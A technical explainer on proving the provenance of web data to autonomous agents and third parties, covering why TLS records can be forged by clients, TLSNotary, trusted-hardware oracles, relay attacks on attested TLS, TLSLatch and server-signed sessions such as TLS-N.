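# Authenticating web data for autonomous agents when HTTPS is not enough

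## What an HTTPS connection proves, and to whom

Browsers and other programs use HTTPS to fetch web pages and data. HTTPS sends ordinary web requests and responses (HTTP) through Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts them. TLS also lets the program that opens the connection (the client) check that the machine that answers (the server) has the right to answer for a given domain name.

Engineers built HTTPS for two parties, typically a person's browser and a website. Many clients are now autonomous agents, which are programs, often built around a large language model, that gather information and then act on it, for example by placing an order or releasing a payment, without a person approving each step. An agent often gets web data from a tool or another agent, and its operator may later have to show an auditor or a trading partner why it acted as it did. In both situations, someone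 needs to know the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and which parties handled it. HTTPS proves part of this to the client and almost none of it to anyone else, because of what the server signs and what it only encrypts.

### From certificate to encrypted record

Before any client connects, a website's operator creates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key. A certification authority, an organization whose signatures browsers and operating systems accept, checks that the operator controls the domain. It then signs a certificate that links the domain name to the public key.

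*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the current version of the protocol and is a minor update of the earlier text. A connection opens with a handshake, usually in five steps, in which the two machines agree on secret keys and the server identifies itself.

1. The client picks a secret random number x and sends X = g^x, together with a random value and a list of the ciphers it supports. Here g is a public element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly recover x from g^x.
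2. The server picks its own secret y and replies with Y = g^y and a random value of its own. The client computes Y^x and the server computes X^y. Both results equal g^(xy), which an eavesdropper who saw only X and Y cannot work out.
3. From g^(xy) and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the messages so far, both machines derive the same keys. They encrypt everything that follows. The server sends its certificate.
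4. The server signs the handshake with the private key that belongs to the certificate.
5. Each side sends a "Finished" message, a check value that it computes over the handshake with a derived key. This confirms that both derived the same keys and that nobody changed a message on the way.

The server signs data only in step 4. It signs 64 space characters, the label "TLS 1.3, server CertificateVerify", a zero byte, and a hash of the handshake messages up to and including the certificate. X and Y are among those messages, so the signature ties the domain's long-term key to this one exchange of secrets. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) therefore treats the certificate key as a reusable credential, separate from the short-lived secrets of a session. Someone who steals the certificate key can impersonate the site in new connections, but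 the theft alone does not reveal the keys of an honest earlier session.

The server signs before the client sends its request, so the signature covers neither the request nor the response. A client that returns within seven days can resume its session using a key from its previous visit, and the server then sends no certificate or signature.

After the handshake, the client and server derive two session keys, one for data sent in each direction. A session key is a secret that the two share for one connection. The server encrypts its responses with one of these keys, and the client holds the same key to decrypt them.

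The data travels in records of at most 16,384 bytes. To make one, the server computes

C = AEAD-Encrypt(K, N, A, P)

where K is the session key, N a number that both sides derive from the record's place in the sequence, A the record's header and P the text. AEAD stands for authenticated encryption with associated data. Its output is the encrypted text plus a tag, a short check value that depends on the key and on every byte of the record. Decryption returns either the text or an error. An attacker on the network who lacks K cannot alter a record, repeat it or move it out of order without causing that error.

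If a client decrypts a record without an error, the record must therefore have been made by someone who holds K. Only the client and the server hold K, so if the client did not make the record, the server did. This argument is sound, but only the client is in a position to assert that it did not make the record itself.

### Twelve millimetres or sixty-two

Suppose an insurer's agent pays a farmer if a certain weather site reports more than 50 mm of rain for the day. The farmer's software fetches the page and passes the result to the agent. One day, the site reports 12 mm.

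The farmer's client decrypts the record and finds "12 mm". It changes the 1 to a 6 and encrypts the text again with the same K, N and A, which produces a record with a valid tag. The header stays the same because the new text is the same length as the old one. AES-GCM, a standard cipher, encrypts each byte of text separately with a stream of key bytes, so under that cipher the forged record differs from the genuine one only in the tag and one byte of encrypted text. The client gives the record and the key to the agent, which decrypts the record without an error, reads "62 mm" and pays.

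The farmer did this without breaking any encryption. *Proxying Is Enough*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, explains that TLS encrypts data symmetrically, so a client can encrypt any text it likes and attribute it to the server. The *Motivation* page of TLSNotary, a project that develops one of the remedies, makes the same point about the tag. The tag is a keyed hash and the client has the key, so the client can change the data after the session and compute a new hash to match. TLS doesn't provide non-repudiation, which would prevent a signer from disowning what it signed. *PDFS* (Guarnizo and Szalachowski, 2018), a proposal for feeding web data to smart contracts, says that non-repudiation was never a goal of TLS. The agent would need a transferable proof, meaning evidence of origin that convinces someone who was not party to the connection.

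The farmer could record the whole session and give the agent everything: both opening messages, the certificate, the server's signature, all the records and the secret number x. The agent could then repeat every calculation. It would find that the certificate is valid and that the signature is genuine and covers X and Y. It would compute the shared secret as Y^x, derive K from it, and use K to open the last record, which reads "62 mm" and carries a correct tag. Every check succeeds even though the record is forged, because the server signed a hash of only the handshake messages, and the forgery comes after them. From the recording the agent can conclude that a machine with the site's private key once completed a handshake with somebody, but it can conclude nothing about the rain.

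Building a more elaborate proof around the recording does not fix the problem. In *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for giving agents a verifiable identity, an agent records its own TLS session. It then proves, without revealing the session, that the certificate is valid, that the keys follow from the handshake, that the tag is correct and that the data matches a published hash. The paper describes no outside witness to the session. All four statements are also true of the forged "62 mm" record if the client publishes the hash of the altered text, so the forgery would seem to pass.

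To prevent a client from forging a server's response, someone has to change who holds the keys or the records. A second party could withhold part of the key until the client has committed to a text, or could copy the encrypted record as it travels from the server. The client's software could run where the client's owner cannot access the key. Or the site could sign the content itself, which ordinary TLS does not provide for.

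There are good reasons to leave things as they are. *HDKEM* (Shakib, Hafeez and Munir, 2026) presents a design for connections that leave no evidence behind. It argues that signatures in a handshake create a record that any outsider can check, which the parties never asked for. Such a record helps when a vendor signs a software update and wants to stand by it, but it can do harm when two organizations only want a private channel and one of them ends up with lasting proof of every session. The paper calls a protocol deniable if the accuser, working alone, could have produced a transcript of the same form.

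By that test, TLS is deniable in part. The server's signature proves that it took part in a handshake, but the farmer and the site can each deny the content because either could have written the other's half of the conversation. This matters little for a weather report. It matters more for a bank statement or a patient's messages to a clinic, because if every server signed every response, a thief who copied the file could prove to any buyer that it was genuine. TLSNotary, which is designed to make web data provable, raises a similar concern about signing everything, because a user who shared all the signed data could reveal far more than necessary. Shakib and colleagues would leave the channel deniable and let an application sign only the messages for which evidence is needed.

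### Five questions about one number

Ideally, the insurer's agent would check five things before it pays: which domain sent the figure, whether anyone can prove this to others, whether the figure is current, who wrote it, and whether it is true. People often use "authentic" to cover all five, but a scheme that settles one may not settle the others.

HTTPS answers the first question well, for the client. The forged record shows that it leaves the second unanswered.

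TLS gives only partial assurance that data is fresh. The random values in the opening messages give every connection its own keys, and the sequence numbers stop an attacker from replaying a record within a connection, so the client can be sure that the response belongs to the connection it has just opened. But the client cannot tell from TLS when the site produced the figure, which may have been cached since the morning. Someone who receives evidence later has even less assurance, because the evidence may come from an old connection. The farmer could use a genuine proof that the site reported 62 mm during last month's storm to support a false claim about today. To guard against this, the agent would have to look for a date in the page or require the proof to include a random number that the agent had chosen that day.

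TLS does not answer the fourth question, who wrote the figure. Many sites hire a content delivery network, a company whose machines around the world keep copies of its customers' pages and answer visitors on their behalf. The TLS connection then ends at the network's machine, which holds the session keys and handles the page in plain form before encrypting it. The site's own server sits behind a separate connection that the visitor never sees. The IETF standard *Delegated Credentials for TLS and DTLS* (2023) provides for this arrangement. The holder of a certificate signs a small data structure containing a second public key and a period of validity, and a front-end machine can then identify itself with that second key. The site's owner has approved all this, but the client has verified only the domain name, not the author. Sites without such a network may also serve content they did not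 write. A weather site may republish readings from a national service, and a forum serves whatever its members post.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) also use a weather site as an example in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of what cryptographic tools and AI can do for each other. A trusted system can guarantee that a report of rain in New York came from the site its user named, but not that it rained. They add that the trustworthiness of a source is often a strong proxy for that of its data, and an insurer relies on this when it names the site in the policy. No scheme that works on the connection alone can protect against a broken rain gauge, or against prompt injection, which is text that really comes from the site but was written to mislead the agent reading it.

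### When an agent needs more than HTTPS

An agent that opens the connection itself, on a machine it can rely on, is in the client's position and has already checked the domain. If it acts only on its own behalf and nobody will ask it for evidence, a cryptographic proof of the same page would take extra work and only confirm the domain again.

An agent may instead get data through an intermediary, by calling a search tool that returns the text of a page, reading a cached copy, or taking a figure from another agent. TLS then protects only the connection between the intermediary and the agent, so the agent has verified the intermediary's domain but not the weather site's. The intermediary decrypted the original and could have changed 12 to 62. *TrustedARI* (2026) considers agents whose requests pass through a shared routing layer that helps construct each request. It finds that some existing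 proof schemes, if used in this setting, would expose the request to the router in plain text.

An agent that appears to fetch a page directly can face the same problem if it runs on a machine it cannot trust. Lin and colleagues describe an attack in which whoever controls the environment intercepts the agent's call, replaces the genuine response with a forged one, and passes it to the agent's program, which then does everything else correctly. The agent cannot independently check the network connection, the memory or the list of certification authorities, because the host supplies all three.

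In the remaining case, the agent's operator must convince someone else of what the agent read. The insurer's agent may have read "12 mm" over a valid HTTPS connection and refused to pay. Six months later, the farmer disputes the refusal before a regulator. By then the page has changed, and the insurer could have edited the agent's log.

Often the easiest remedy is for the doubting party to fetch the page itself. In the rainfall example, the insurer's agent could do this as long as the page is public, still shows the day's figure and looks the same to every visitor. This doesn't work when the data is behind a login. Luo and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants to activate a rental contract that requires a credit score above 750. Her bank shows her the score after she enters her password. A checker who fetched the page would need her password too, and could then read much more than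 the score.

Websites can partly solve this problem with OAuth, a system that lets a user authorize one service to read data from another. TLSNotary lists its drawbacks: the site has to offer it and many have no incentive to, the permission often covers more data than needed, and the site learns of the access and can block it. Where OAuth is missing, applications fall back on screenshots and copied page text, as Hendrik points out in *Liberate Your User Data with zkTLS*, a conference talk on TLSNotary, but anyone can alter these without needing a cryptographic key.

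A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out by rule, so it could replace the insurer's agent. Every computer that validates the ledger runs the contract, and all must reach the same result. If each of them fetched the weather page separately, some would fetch it before an update and some after, and they would disagree about whether to pay. The contract also could not safely take part in a TLS connection. Everything on such a ledger is visible to all observers by default, as Allen and colleagues note, and anyone who can read the session key can use it to forge messages. A smart contract can therefore use only what is already on the blockchain. Someone else has to fetch the rainfall figure and put it there, so the contract is always a third party, and ordinary HTTPS cannot prove to it that the figure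 came from the weather site.

### The parties and the tools

An oracle is a service that brings outside data to a smart contract. Researchers now also use the word for services that bring outside data to other programs.

In the rainfall example, the farmer's client is the prover, the party that fetched the data and wants to show where it came from. The insurer's agent, or the contract that takes its place, is the verifier, the party that must be convinced. Many schemes add a notary, a third party that takes part in the TLS session or observes it, then signs a statement about it. Any number of verifiers can check that statement later. One organization can act as both notary and verifier. Names for the notary vary, and *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) lists "TLS oracle", "verifier", "proxy" and "attestor". The resulting evidence is called a web proof.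 Many developers call it zkTLS, after zero-knowledge proofs, but Kalka and Kirejczyk prefer "web proof" because some of the schemes don't depend on zero-knowledge proofs.

Two-party computation (2PC) lets two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. It is the smallest case of multi-party computation (MPC). In TLS, it lets the farmer's client and a notary act jointly as the client in the handshake. Each holds a share of the session key, so neither can encrypt a record alone. The calculation by itself leaves nothing for an outsider to check, as Allen and colleagues observe of MPC in general, which is why the notary's signature matters.

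A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the secret data behind it. The farmer could prove that the figure in a record exceeds 50 without disclosing the account number on the same page. The proof does not show where the record came from, so somebody else has to establish that first.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. If the program that fetches the weather page runs inside a TEE, the session key stays there and the farmer never gets it. The processor can also sign a statement of which program is running and what it produced, and send it to a distant party. This is called remote attestation. The 2026 paper *πCreds* divides the oracles that handle private web data into two families, one built on TEEs and the other on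 multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs. According to the paper, both work with existing websites without changes to the sites.

The tools differ in what their users must trust. According to Allen and colleagues, zero-knowledge proofs rely only on the difficulty of certain mathematical problems. Users of a TEE must trust the company that made the processor, and must also trust that the chip has no side channels, which are indirect signals, such as timing, that can leak its secrets. Multi-party computation requires that the parties do not collude. If the notary secretly gave the farmer its share of the key, the farmer would have all of K and could again forge any rainfall figure.

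## The first outside witnesses, from 2013: an auditor with part of the key, and sealed hardware

TLSNotary grew out of a problem with buying bitcoins. In 2013 a buyer could pay a seller by bank transfer and wait for the coins, but the seller could keep the money and deny that it had arrived. A buyer could also claim a payment that never happened. According to TLSNotary's project history, banks were hostile to the trade, and most people had to use a central exchange or a service that held the coins for them.

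In April 2013 Dan Smidt proposed another way on the Bitcoin Talk forum. A bank's website already shows customers their transfers over an encrypted connection. If a customer could record that connection in a form nobody could fake, the recording would serve as a receipt.

By November the plan combined the recording with a "2 of 3 multisig", a lock on the coins that any two of three key holders can open together (Gibson, 2013, *Transferring btc-fiat using ssl logging and oracles*). The buyer, the seller and an arbitrator each hold one key. If the trade goes well, the two traders release the coins themselves. If they disagree, the arbitrator looks at the evidence from the bank and signs with whichever trader is in the right.

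The arbitrator, a stranger to both traders, faces the same problem as the insurer's agent in the rainfall example, because the person who supplies the recording also holds the session key and could have forged it. The developers first tried running the session on a rented Amazon machine that they had locked against changes. They later judged this clever and possible but not very practical, according to TLSNotary's development posts, and turned to withholding part of the key from the client. A mathematical insight in early 2014 removed a security flaw in the rough version, and they released test software in June and a paper in September. A September announcement, *TLSNotary* (2014), named Bitsquare, a planned peer-to-peer exchange with its own arbitrators, as the best fit for the tool.

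### The missing key

The design depended on two features of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 that later versions changed.

Current TLS uses a single key to encrypt a record and to compute its tag. Older versions, which called the tag a message authentication code (MAC), could use separate keys, so a client could hold the key that decrypts the server's records and still be unable to forge one. Dierks and Rescorla (2006) state in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.1* that forging a MAC is infeasible without knowing its secret.

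The other feature was the way the two machines derived their keys. In the mode that TLSNotary used, the client chose a random "premaster secret" and encrypted it with the public key in the server's certificate. Both sides then put it through a pseudorandom function, which stretches a secret into a long string of random-looking bytes. OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, gives the formula in a comment in its code:

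PRF(secret, label, seed) = P_MD5(S1, label + seed) XOR P_SHA-1(S2, label + seed)

S1 and S2 are the two halves of the secret. P_MD5 stretches S1 using the hash function MD5, P_SHA-1 stretches S2 using SHA-1, and XOR combines the two resulting strings bit by bit. TLS applied the formula twice, first to turn the premaster secret into a "master secret" and then to turn the master secret into the session's keys. It used two hash functions so that the keys would stay safe if one of them turned out to be weak. But this also meant that someone who knew only one half of the secret could compute the whole of the corresponding string, though they needed the other string to get a key.

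In *TLSNotary*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Gibson (2014) described how a client and an auditor could exploit this. The protocol, with the key derivation filled in, runs as follows.

1. The client picks one half of the premaster secret and the auditor picks the other. The auditor encrypts its half with the bank's public key before handing it over. Under RSA, the encryption method in use here, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their product: a^e × b^e = (ab)^e. The client can therefore combine both contributions into the message that the bank expects while knowing only its own.
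2. The client stretches its half with MD5 and the auditor stretches the other half with SHA-1. They exchange parts of the results, after which each knows one half of the master secret.
3. Each stretches its half of the master secret in the same way. The auditor sends the client its string except for the bytes that belong to the server's MAC key. The client can now compute every session key but that one.
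4. The client logs in to the bank, requests the statement and receives the encrypted response. It cannot yet check the tag on it.
5. The client sends the auditor a hash of the encrypted response. This is a commitment: it fixes the response without revealing it.
6. The auditor releases the bytes it kept back. The client computes the server's MAC key and checks that the response is genuine.
7. If the client is content to share the page, it gives the auditor the response and the means to decrypt it. The auditor compares the response with the hash and checks the tag.

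Suppose the buyer tries to alter his statement with the trick that turned 12 mm into 62. He needs a valid tag to commit to the altered statement in step 5, but he doesn't yet have the key to compute one. After step 6 he can forge records, but none will match the hash he has already sent. The bank can compute valid tags throughout because only it has the private key that recovers both halves of the premaster secret.

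The auditor learns little before step 7. It never has a complete session key, and it sees neither the password nor the page. The arrangement weakens the client's secrets, because combining the two encrypted halves restricts the form they can take. Gibson estimated that the randomness protecting the session from outsiders fell from 46 bytes to about 21. The client had only 12 bytes of protection against the auditor, although the auditor would have had too little time to exploit this in practice. Each audit covered a single response from the server. Gibson also worried that the page might contain a session cookie, a token that keeps a user logged in, and suggested that users log out before revealing anything.

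### From an auditor to a notary

After step 7, the auditor is convinced but cannot convince anyone else. A third person could not tell whether the auditor had released the missing bytes too early, so the client would have to arrange a live session with everyone who wanted proof.

The developers therefore separated witnessing a session from reading the page. In this version, a notary follows steps 1 to 6 and then signs three values, (S, H, N), where S is the secret material it withheld, H is the hash of the encrypted response and N is the website's public key. By signing, the notary asserts that the client sent H before receiving S, in a session with the site that owns N. The client puts the secrets, the encrypted response and the signature into a file and can show it to anyone who trusts the notary. The notary never receives the page, even in encrypted form. The three values include no date,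 so the signature does not show that the page is recent.

This gives the traders transferable proof, but a notary who conspires with the buyer can hand over S at the start and sign anyway. To avoid putting a person in charge of the notary, the developers ran it on an Amazon server. By their account, they had configured the server so that even they could not log in and could only switch it off. Their browser extension, PageSigner, checked the server's set-up before each session. Users relied on Amazon and the configuration rather than on an individual's honesty.

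### How SHA-256 ended the design

The version of TLS that made the protocol impossible was already six years old when the paper appeared. Dierks and Rescorla (2008), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2*, replaced the combination of MD5 and SHA-1, and every cipher suite in their document derives keys with SHA-256 alone:

PRF(secret, label, seed) = P_SHA256(secret, label + seed)

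The whole secret now goes into one function, which mixes all of its bits together. Someone with half of the secret cannot do half of the computation, so the client and the auditor have no separate strings to exchange. If they pooled their halves to run the function, whoever ran it would learn every key. They could still compute SHA-256 jointly under two-party computation, as modern TLSNotary does, but that is far more demanding than exchanging a few bytes.

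Hal Finney, a cryptographer at PGP Corporation, had run into the same obstacle in 2008. His conference slides, *Looking Over Virtual Shoulders* (Finney, 2008), split the MD5 and SHA-1 parts between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice got the keys for sending to the server and Bob got the keys for receiving from it, so Bob could watch the server's data arrive and be sure of its origin. Finney used general two-party computation to combine their halves of the premaster secret, which took two minutes on a laptop and 300 MB of traffic. His last slide noted that TLS 1.2, released the previous Friday, was a problem for this scheme.

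TLSNotary worked while websites still accepted older versions of TLS. As sites moved to TLS 1.2, the developers changed PageSigner so that the notary alone generated the session's keys. The client still couldn't get the keys until it had committed to a response, but the user lost the protection against the notary. Anyone who broke into the notary's server and also tapped the user's connection could read the page. The developers warned users of this and called the odds slim but not zero. Until a new version removed the weakness in November 2021, the privacy of each session depended on a sealed machine.

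### A witness inside the processor

Town Crier, a 2016 system by Fan Zhang, Ari Juels and colleagues, also sealed the witness, but inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where isolation comes from the processor rather than from a cloud account's settings.

In the rainfall example, the smart contract would request the day's figure. A program inside the TEE opens an HTTPS connection to the weather site, checks the certificate, decrypts the page and finds "12 mm". It signs the figure with a private key that exists only inside the TEE, and the computer around it (the host) delivers the signed result to the blockchain. The host also carries the traffic between the program and the site, but only as encrypted records. It cannot change 12 to 62 because it has neither the session key nor the signing key. The program is the only client in the TLS session, so it can use any version of TLS.

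The contract still needs evidence that the signing key is trustworthy, which remote attestation can provide. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) explains the components of remote attestation on Intel's SGX, the kind of TEE that Town Crier used. SGX's term for the isolated area is "enclave".

- The hardware computes a measurement, a hash that identifies the code and starting state of the enclave.
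- The program in the enclave can add a short piece of data of its own, such as a hash of its public key.
- A special enclave from Intel signs the measurement and the added data together. The signed statement is called a quote.
- The verifier follows the signature back to Intel's root certificate and compares the measurement with that of the program it expects.

If the checks succeed, the verifier knows that a genuine Intel processor ran that exact program and that the public key belongs to the program. The verifier can then accept anything signed with the matching private key as the program's output.

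The verifier has to trust several parties. Intel must have built the isolation correctly and must sign quotes only for real enclaves. Someone must have read the program and confirmed that its source code produces the stated measurement, because a quote identifies a faulty program as accurately as a sound one. The certification authorities on the program's list must be honest, as with any HTTPS client. The host can also refuse to run the program or deliver its results, because a TEE doesn't guarantee availability. Allen and colleagues treat availability as a separate property and consider it a strength of blockchains.

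The host can also interfere through the ordinary program that calls the enclave, which Sasaki and colleagues point out is not covered by attestation. That program can alter the enclave's inputs, falsify the operating system's responses to its requests, or call its functions in the wrong order, and the quote remains valid. If the program chooses the web address, for example, it can request the rainfall for another town, so the signed result has to include the address as well as the figure. If the enclave gets the time from the host, the host can supply the wrong one, which undermines any claim that the figure is fresh.

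Sasaki and colleagues propose an additional trusted program, the Attester Daemon, that measures the calling program and its surroundings while they run. The verifier then also has to trust the computer's firmware, boot loader and Linux kernel, which SGX was meant to make unnecessary. A confidential virtual machine, a newer form of TEE, also gives the verifier much more code to trust, because it puts a complete operating system and its applications inside the protected area. This lets existing software run with few changes.

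### When the request contains a password

The rainfall figure is public, so the host can read it. The insurer cares only about integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the figure. To ensure that, the TEE still has to keep two keys secret from the host. The host could use the session key to forge the site's records, as the farmer did, or use the signing key to sign a made-up figure without contacting the site.

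To fetch a credit score or a bank statement, the program has to log in as the user, so the user must send it a password or a session cookie. The relay must then provide confidentiality as well as integrity, hiding from the host both the request and any part of the account page that the user has not agreed to reveal. TLSNotary's auditor didn't have this problem, because the user's own computer logged in and the password stayed there.

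The user also has to know that she is connected to the genuine enclave before she sends anything, because she cannot take back a password that went to the wrong machine. By contrast, a verifier who receives a signed rainfall figure can check the quote afterward and discard the figure if the check fails.

### Extracted keys

All of this assumes that secrets stay inside the TEE, but researchers have repeatedly extracted them. Some have recovered keys through side channels. Others have extracted the keys that sign quotes by attaching equipment to the memory of a machine in their possession. By 2019, the paper on DECO, a later scheme for proving web data, had objected to Town Crier because various attacks on trusted hardware had emerged, according to TLSNotary's history.

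A stolen quote-signing key does more damage than a stolen session key. With a quote-signing key, a thief can use a computer with no TEE to produce a valid quote for a program that never ran, and attach any rainfall figure to it. Until the manufacturer revokes the key, the verifier can't distinguish the forged quote from a genuine one.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven named attacks on TEEs with their ratings under CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of security flaws. The highest rating is 5.9. Two of the attacks, wiretap.fail and TEE.fail, have no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of such flaws. Those figures could mislead someone choosing a relay for web data. Chip makers generally don't offer protection against an attacker with physical access to the machine, which may be reasonable for a company that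 rents servers in a guarded data centre. But if the farmer runs the relay on his own computer, the person with physical access is the one with a reason to cheat. A verifier in that position should consider who holds the machine, and may prefer one held by a cloud provider with no stake in the rainfall.

### Evidence from the wrong machine

Another kind of attack, made public in 2026, targets the connection between the user and the TEE, over which the password would travel. It leaves the processor's protections intact.

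The user's software must check two things on that connection. TLS shows that the server has the right certificate, and a quote shows that a genuine TEE is running the right program. Both checks can succeed even if the certificate and the quote come from different computers. Engineers have tried to link the two checks with "attested TLS", which sends the quote along with the TLS connection. Many designs send it during the handshake. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examined seven ways of linking a quote to the handshake and found that all seven let an attacker relay quotes.

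The simplest attack works on designs in which the user's software sends a random number and checks that the quote contains it. The user connects to an attacker's computer by mistake. The attacker forwards the number to a genuine TEE and passes the resulting quote back to the user. The user's software accepts the quote because it identifies the right program, has a valid signature and contains the number. The user then sends the password to the attacker.

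Other designs put the server's public key in the quote, which then authenticates whoever holds the matching private key. An attacker who obtains that private key can present the genuine machine's quote and sign their own handshake. Needing the private key makes the attack harder, but attested TLS was supposed to help when a key is stolen. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, concludes that designs which fail when the key leaks add little benefit over plain TLS and give a false sense of security.

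The researchers found the attacks with ProVerif, a tool for analysing protocols. ProVerif treats the cryptography as unbreakable, lets an attacker intercept and rearrange every message, and looks for a sequence of messages that violates a stated property. The property here was that if a client accepts a quote in a connection with secret x, and a server produced that quote in a connection with secret y, then x = y. They tested it at three levels:

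| Level | Secret that must match | What the secret depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret g^(xy) | The two key shares |
| 2 | The key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake | Both complete opening messages |
| 3 | The key that encrypts the client's data | The whole handshake up to the server's "Finished" message |

A design that reaches level 3 also reaches the two below it. None of the seven designs reached even level 1.

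Sardar's message lists four affected implementations: Meta's private AI service, Contrast from Edgeless Systems, Cocos AI, and a demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system, without using formal methods, and had not found the relay attack. The researchers notified a vendor in October 2025. The flaw in Cocos AI entered the CVE catalogue in March 2026 as CVE-2026-33697, with a high severity score of 7.5. Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July with a score of 7.4, and the engineers behind one of the vulnerable draft standards withdrew it the same month.

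The researchers first proposed a repair within the handshake, which changed the server's signed message and reached level 2. They do not think attestation inside the handshake can get past level 2 on its own, because the level 3 key depends on messages the two sides are still exchanging. In their August draft, Sardar and colleagues urge developers to wait until the handshake is over before attesting. The quote can then include an "exporter" value, which both sides derive from the secrets of the finished connection. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the user and another to the genuine machine. These connections have different exporter values, so a quote relayed from one to the other fails the user's check.

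The draft also argues that long connections need new attestation from time to time, so software must be able to attest after the handshake anyway, and a second mechanism inside the handshake adds complexity. Sardar co-authored a proposed standard for attestation after the handshake, so he has a stake in the outcome. But the case against the seven designs doesn't depend on his word, because the ProVerif models are public and affected vendors have acknowledged the attacks.

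### TLSLatch and the server's key share

An exporter value is secret, so only the TLS software or an application that works with it can supply one. This is inconvenient for an operator who wants to protect an existing service without modifying it. TLSLatch, the system in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, instead uses the server's key share, the value Y = g^y from the handshake, which any program on the machine can observe on the network.

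A program in the confidential virtual machine watches for outgoing key shares. When it sees one, it confirms that the share belongs to a live connection on that machine and requests a quote containing

b = H(server role, group, Y)

where H is a hash function and "group" identifies the mathematical group in use. On the user's computer, another program lets the first handshake message out and holds back everything after it. It computes b from the Y that it received, compares the result with the quote and opens the gate only if they match. The password cannot leave before then. Afterwards the connection runs as ordinary TLS.

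In its designers' tests on three operating systems, TLSLatch added only 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds to a one-kilobyte request and made a 64-megabyte transfer take 0.4% to 4.6% longer. The server limits performance more, since it needs over three milliseconds to produce each quote and handled about 270 new connections per second. A batch mode that covers many connections with one quote handled about 2,900 per second, or 94% of the rate without attestation, but confirmed them four to five seconds later on average. An agent that reads public rainfall figures could wait that long before paying. Batch mode is unsuitable for sending passwords, because they would already have been sent by the time the connection was confirmed.

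Sardar and colleagues raise a general objection that appears to apply here. They reject another draft standard because its quote contains no shared secret, and they ask how a quote can be tied to a secure channel without one. Y and everything else in b are public. None of their seven ProVerif models covers a design that uses the server's key share, so whether the objection holds depends on what an attacker could do with Y.

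Suppose an attacker sits between the user and the genuine machine and has stolen the machine's certificate key. If he sends the user his own key share, no genuine machine will produce a quote for it, so the user's software refuses the connection. If he forwards the genuine Y with its genuine quote, the user's software accepts the quote and computes the shared secret Y^x. The attacker knows neither x nor y, so he cannot compute the secret or complete the handshake himself. He can only relay the messages unchanged and carry encrypted data that he cannot read.

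The attacker can still create a mismatch by sending the genuine machine a different key share in place of the user's. The two ends then have different secrets but one quote that fits both, which the level 1 test forbids. However, the user's software receives no valid "Finished" message and drops the connection. TLSLatch releases data only after both the quote and the ordinary TLS checks succeed, so the mismatch does not expose the password. TLSLatch seems to answer the objection in the case of a stolen certificate key, although the supporting evidence is a written proof and not a machine-checked model.

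The proof assumes that y never leaves the protected machine, which the quote does not prove. The user has to trust the TLS library, the operating system's kernel and the observing program to keep y inside, and the designers acknowledge that watching packets cannot show that they do. The designers also exclude resumed sessions, in which the server may not generate a new share, and attackers who control a TEE that the user's software would accept. Exporter values would not help against such an attacker, or against one who steals y during the session, because either could derive the same exporter value as the genuine machine.

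The two approaches differ if y leaks after the session ends. The hash b contains nothing the user chose, so an attacker who has the old y, its quote and the certificate key could use all three with a new user and read the traffic, unless the user's software rejects old quotes. An exporter value from the old connection would not match the new connection's value. TLSLatch has a mode for connections between two protected machines in which the server's quote also covers the client's key share. That share is new each time, so an old quote would fail there too. The ordinary mode could probably get the same protection if b included the client's share, since the observing program on the server already sees it.

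## Websites and publishers that sign what they serve, 2017 to 2026

If the weather site signed its own figures, the insurer's agent would not need an auditor or a sealed processor. The site would sign the page with its private key, which the farmer's client never holds, although it does hold the session keys. The farmer could then pass on the page and its signature, and the agent could check them with the site's public key. If the farmer changed 12 to 62, the check would fail.

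Engineers have designed at least four ways for websites and publishers to sign what they serve. TLS-N adds a signature to the TLS session. Signed HTTP Exchanges and RFC 9421 attach signatures to HTTP messages. C2PA puts the signature in the file, where it can remain after the connection closes.

### TLS-N: a signature on the whole session

*TLS-N* (Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues, 2018) extended TLS 1.3 so that the server can sign a summary of the session. The client requests the feature during the handshake. If the server accepts, it adds every record, in both directions, to a running summary. When the client sends a "Return Evidence" message, the server signs the summary with the private key of its TLS certificate, so the site needs no new key.

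The summary includes the client's requests because a reply can be useless without the request it answers. A financial site might reply "$10" to a request for a share price without repeating the company's name. If the site signed only the reply, the client could present it as the price of any share. The farmer could likewise present a wetter town's rainfall as local.

The server builds the summary in four steps.

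1. It cuts each record into chunks, 16 bytes long in most of the tests, and computes a commitment c = H(chunk, salt) for each. H is a hash function, and the salt is a random-looking string that both machines derive from the session's secrets.
2. It hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and a change to any chunk changes the final value. The last hash also takes in the record's length and its sender. The result is the record's fingerprint, h.
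3. It chains the fingerprints together: s_i = H(1, s_(i−1), h_i). The server has to store only the latest s, however long the session lasts.
4. It signs a hash of the last s, the session's settings and two times, one from the handshake and one from the moment of signing.

After the session, the client decides what to show. To hide a chunk, it gives the verifier the commitment but keeps the salt secret. The verifier can still rebuild the tree and check the signature. Alice, who needs to prove her credit score for a rental contract, could reveal the score and hide the rest of her bank's page. Without the salts, the verifier could discover a hidden account balance, which has a limited number of likely values, by hashing each one until it found a match.

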